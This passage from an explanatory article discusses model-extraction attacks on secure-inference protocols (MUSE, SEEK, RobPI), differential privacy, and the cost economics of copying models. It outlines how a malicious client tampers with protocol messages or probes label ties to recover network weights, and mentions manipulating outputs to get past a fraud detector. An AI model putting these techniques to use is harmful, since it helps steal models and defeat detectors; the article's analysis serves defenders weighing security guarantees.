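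Doing this throughout the network removes every ReLU and leaves the client with linear equations for the weights. If the model returns ten scores, each query provides ten equations. Lehmkuhl and colleagues needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses answers alone. According to their conference slides, they recovered the weights perfectly and tested networks 100 times deeper than the earlier attack had handled. The protocols were designed to protect both sides, but they made the model easier to steal than an ordinary service would have.

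The MUSE protocol attaches a tag to the client's shares to stop the client from altering them. In the simplest version, the server picks secret numbers α and β and gives the client αc + β along with its share c. A client who adds 100 to c must also add 100α to the tag, but doesn't know α. If α has 2⁴⁰ possible values, a guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A further step releases the data the client needs for the next computation only if the client's input is valid.

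Lehmkuhl and colleagues proved that the complete MUSE protocol is secure against malicious clients. Once a client submits an input, the computation takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the additional work happens before the client submits the input. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses 23 to 29 times less communication than MUSE and runs up to 11.4 times as fast.

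A year after MUSE, *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) described a stronger attack based on the same kind of tampering. It needs only labels, whereas the earlier attack needed scores. The client finds a point where two classes are tied, then shifts the input to one neuron and checks whether the tie still holds. If the neuron's sum is −3, adding 2 changes nothing because ReLU still returns 0, but adding 4 breaks the tie. By repeatedly halving the range between these shifts, the client finds that the tie starts to break at 3 and so learns the sum.

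On ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, Chen and Fan needed fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. Extracting all the weights would therefore take around half a billion queries.

SEEK targets protocols that assume semi-honest clients and does not break the MUSE protocol. Chen and Fan write that protocols with malicious security prevent both attacks. Their result shows that the providers of the older protocols could not have stopped the leak by withholding scores.

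Malicious clients may also have goals other than extraction. *RobPI* (2026) presents an attack on semi-honest protocols that lets the client change the model's output, which could help someone get past a fraud detector.

### What a guarantee would change

The main benefit of a proof is that it can cover attacks that are not yet known. Lehmkuhl and colleagues had never seen the SEEK attack when they designed MUSE, but they had proved their protocol secure against every efficient way of tampering with the messages, so they did not need a new defence when SEEK appeared. Anyone using a heuristic defence has to test it again each time someone publishes another attack.

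Differential privacy brought a similar change to the release of personal data. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* recounts how researchers first proposed rules for making datasets anonymous. One of them, k-anonymity, makes each person's record look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. These methods all proved vulnerable to attackers who combined the released data with other information. In the best-known case, researchers identified people in a dataset of film ratings that Netflix had released by matching it with ratings the same people had posted publicly on IMDb.

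Extraction defences have often failed because their designers did not expect the attacker to have photographs from the right domain, a second account or a good pre-trained model.

Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of eᵋ. If ε is 0.1, including Jane Smith's medical record makes any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. This limit holds for every attacker, including one who knows all the other records.

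The losses also add up predictably, so the data owner can set a budget in advance and stop the analyses when it runs out. For example, ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

A model owner would benefit from a similar running total, and the simplest quantity to count is information. On the circle from the first section, suppose the attacker wants to narrow the line's position to an interval of 0.001 radians and learn which side is labelled 1. There are about 6,283 possibilities, and distinguishing them takes log₂ 6,283, or about 12.6 bits. Each label provides at most one bit, so no attacker can be sure of success with fewer than 13 queries. The binary search uses exactly 13.

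This guarantee holds against every possible method, but a service that can answer only 12 queries has no commercial value. For a chatbot, counting bits would be far too cautious. A reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 16,600 bits, and most of those bits may not help someone build a copy. A practical budget would have to measure how much each answer improves the best copy an attacker could make, and it would have to cover all of the attacker's accounts together. The proof-of-work defence by Dziedzic and colleagues keeps a running total for each account, but that total measures the privacy of training records.

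Proofs can also save owners from spending money on defences that cannot work. An owner who knows the results on random label flips has little reason to give customers wrong labels in this way. An owner who accepts Karchmer's argument would not pay for a monitor sold as able to recognise every attack from the queries alone, and might invest in identity checks instead.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

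Many companies may not need a formal guarantee if copying their models is expensive enough. Shafran and colleagues argue that attackers face costs similar to the owner's, so the practical threat is often smaller than researchers claim.

Labelling the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, for example, would cost about $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon, and the images themselves are practically free. An attack with 20 million synthetic queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At one cent per query, it would cost $200,000.

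The same calculation is much less reassuring when the attacker has images from the right domain. Shafran and colleagues found that 3,000 such images, 5% of the dataset, were enough to extract a model. That attack saves money as long as each query costs less than $0.80, and at one cent per query it costs $30.

Wang, Yang and Ding draw the opposite conclusion from their toxic comment detector. Its owner trained it on 159,566 labelled comments, which would cost more than $1,000 to label at one cent each. An attacker needed 1,000 queries, or $10 at the same price, to reach 90% of its performance.

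But the attacker could have spent the $10 on 1,000 human labels. The service saves the attacker money only if training on its answers produces a better copy than training on those labels would. Shafran and colleagues found that attackers with suitable data got little more than labels from the victim model, and could sometimes have bought labels for less elsewhere. This argument is weaker for a commercial chatbot, because a person would charge far more than the chatbot to write a long solution to a programming problem.

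Claims about cost also depend on which attacks the designers tested. The proof-of-work defence, for example, slowed some attacks far more than others. An owner who relies on extraction being too expensive needs to know the cost of the cheapest attack, including unpublished ones. If a theorem showed that no attacker could succeed with fewer than ten million queries, and each query cost one cent, copying the model would cost at least $100,000.

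### When deployments break the assumptions

A stronger objection is that a theorem protects a real system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions. The protocols that the MUSE attack broke had correct security proofs, but the proofs assumed that clients would follow the protocol. A company that trusted the word "secure" without checking that assumption would have been worse off than one that ran an ordinary prediction service.

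A protocol that replaces the assumption with a weaker one must still be implemented correctly. Lehmkuhl and colleagues warn that their public code is a prototype and that some components needed for full security are incomplete.

Differential privacy has run into similar difficulties. The standard privacy proof for training neural networks assumes that each batch of examples is picked uniformly at random. As *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* notes, many implementations instead shuffle the dataset and work through it in order, which the proof doesn't cover. Strong privacy can also make a model less accurate, particularly for patients with rare conditions, so developers often choose a privacy budget (ε) too large to guarantee much. With ε = 8, one person's record could make a result nearly 3,000 times more likely.

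The article therefore suggests that developers also attack their own models. When the theorem allows attackers to learn a lot, such a test shows how much a particular attacker can learn, but it does not replace the theorem's limit on all attackers.

Heuristic defences such as PRADA also rest on assumptions, but their designers do not always list them. A proof at least gives an owner a list of conditions to check before deploying the system. For the semi-honest protocols, one of those conditions was that customers follow the protocol, which any customer with altered software could violate.
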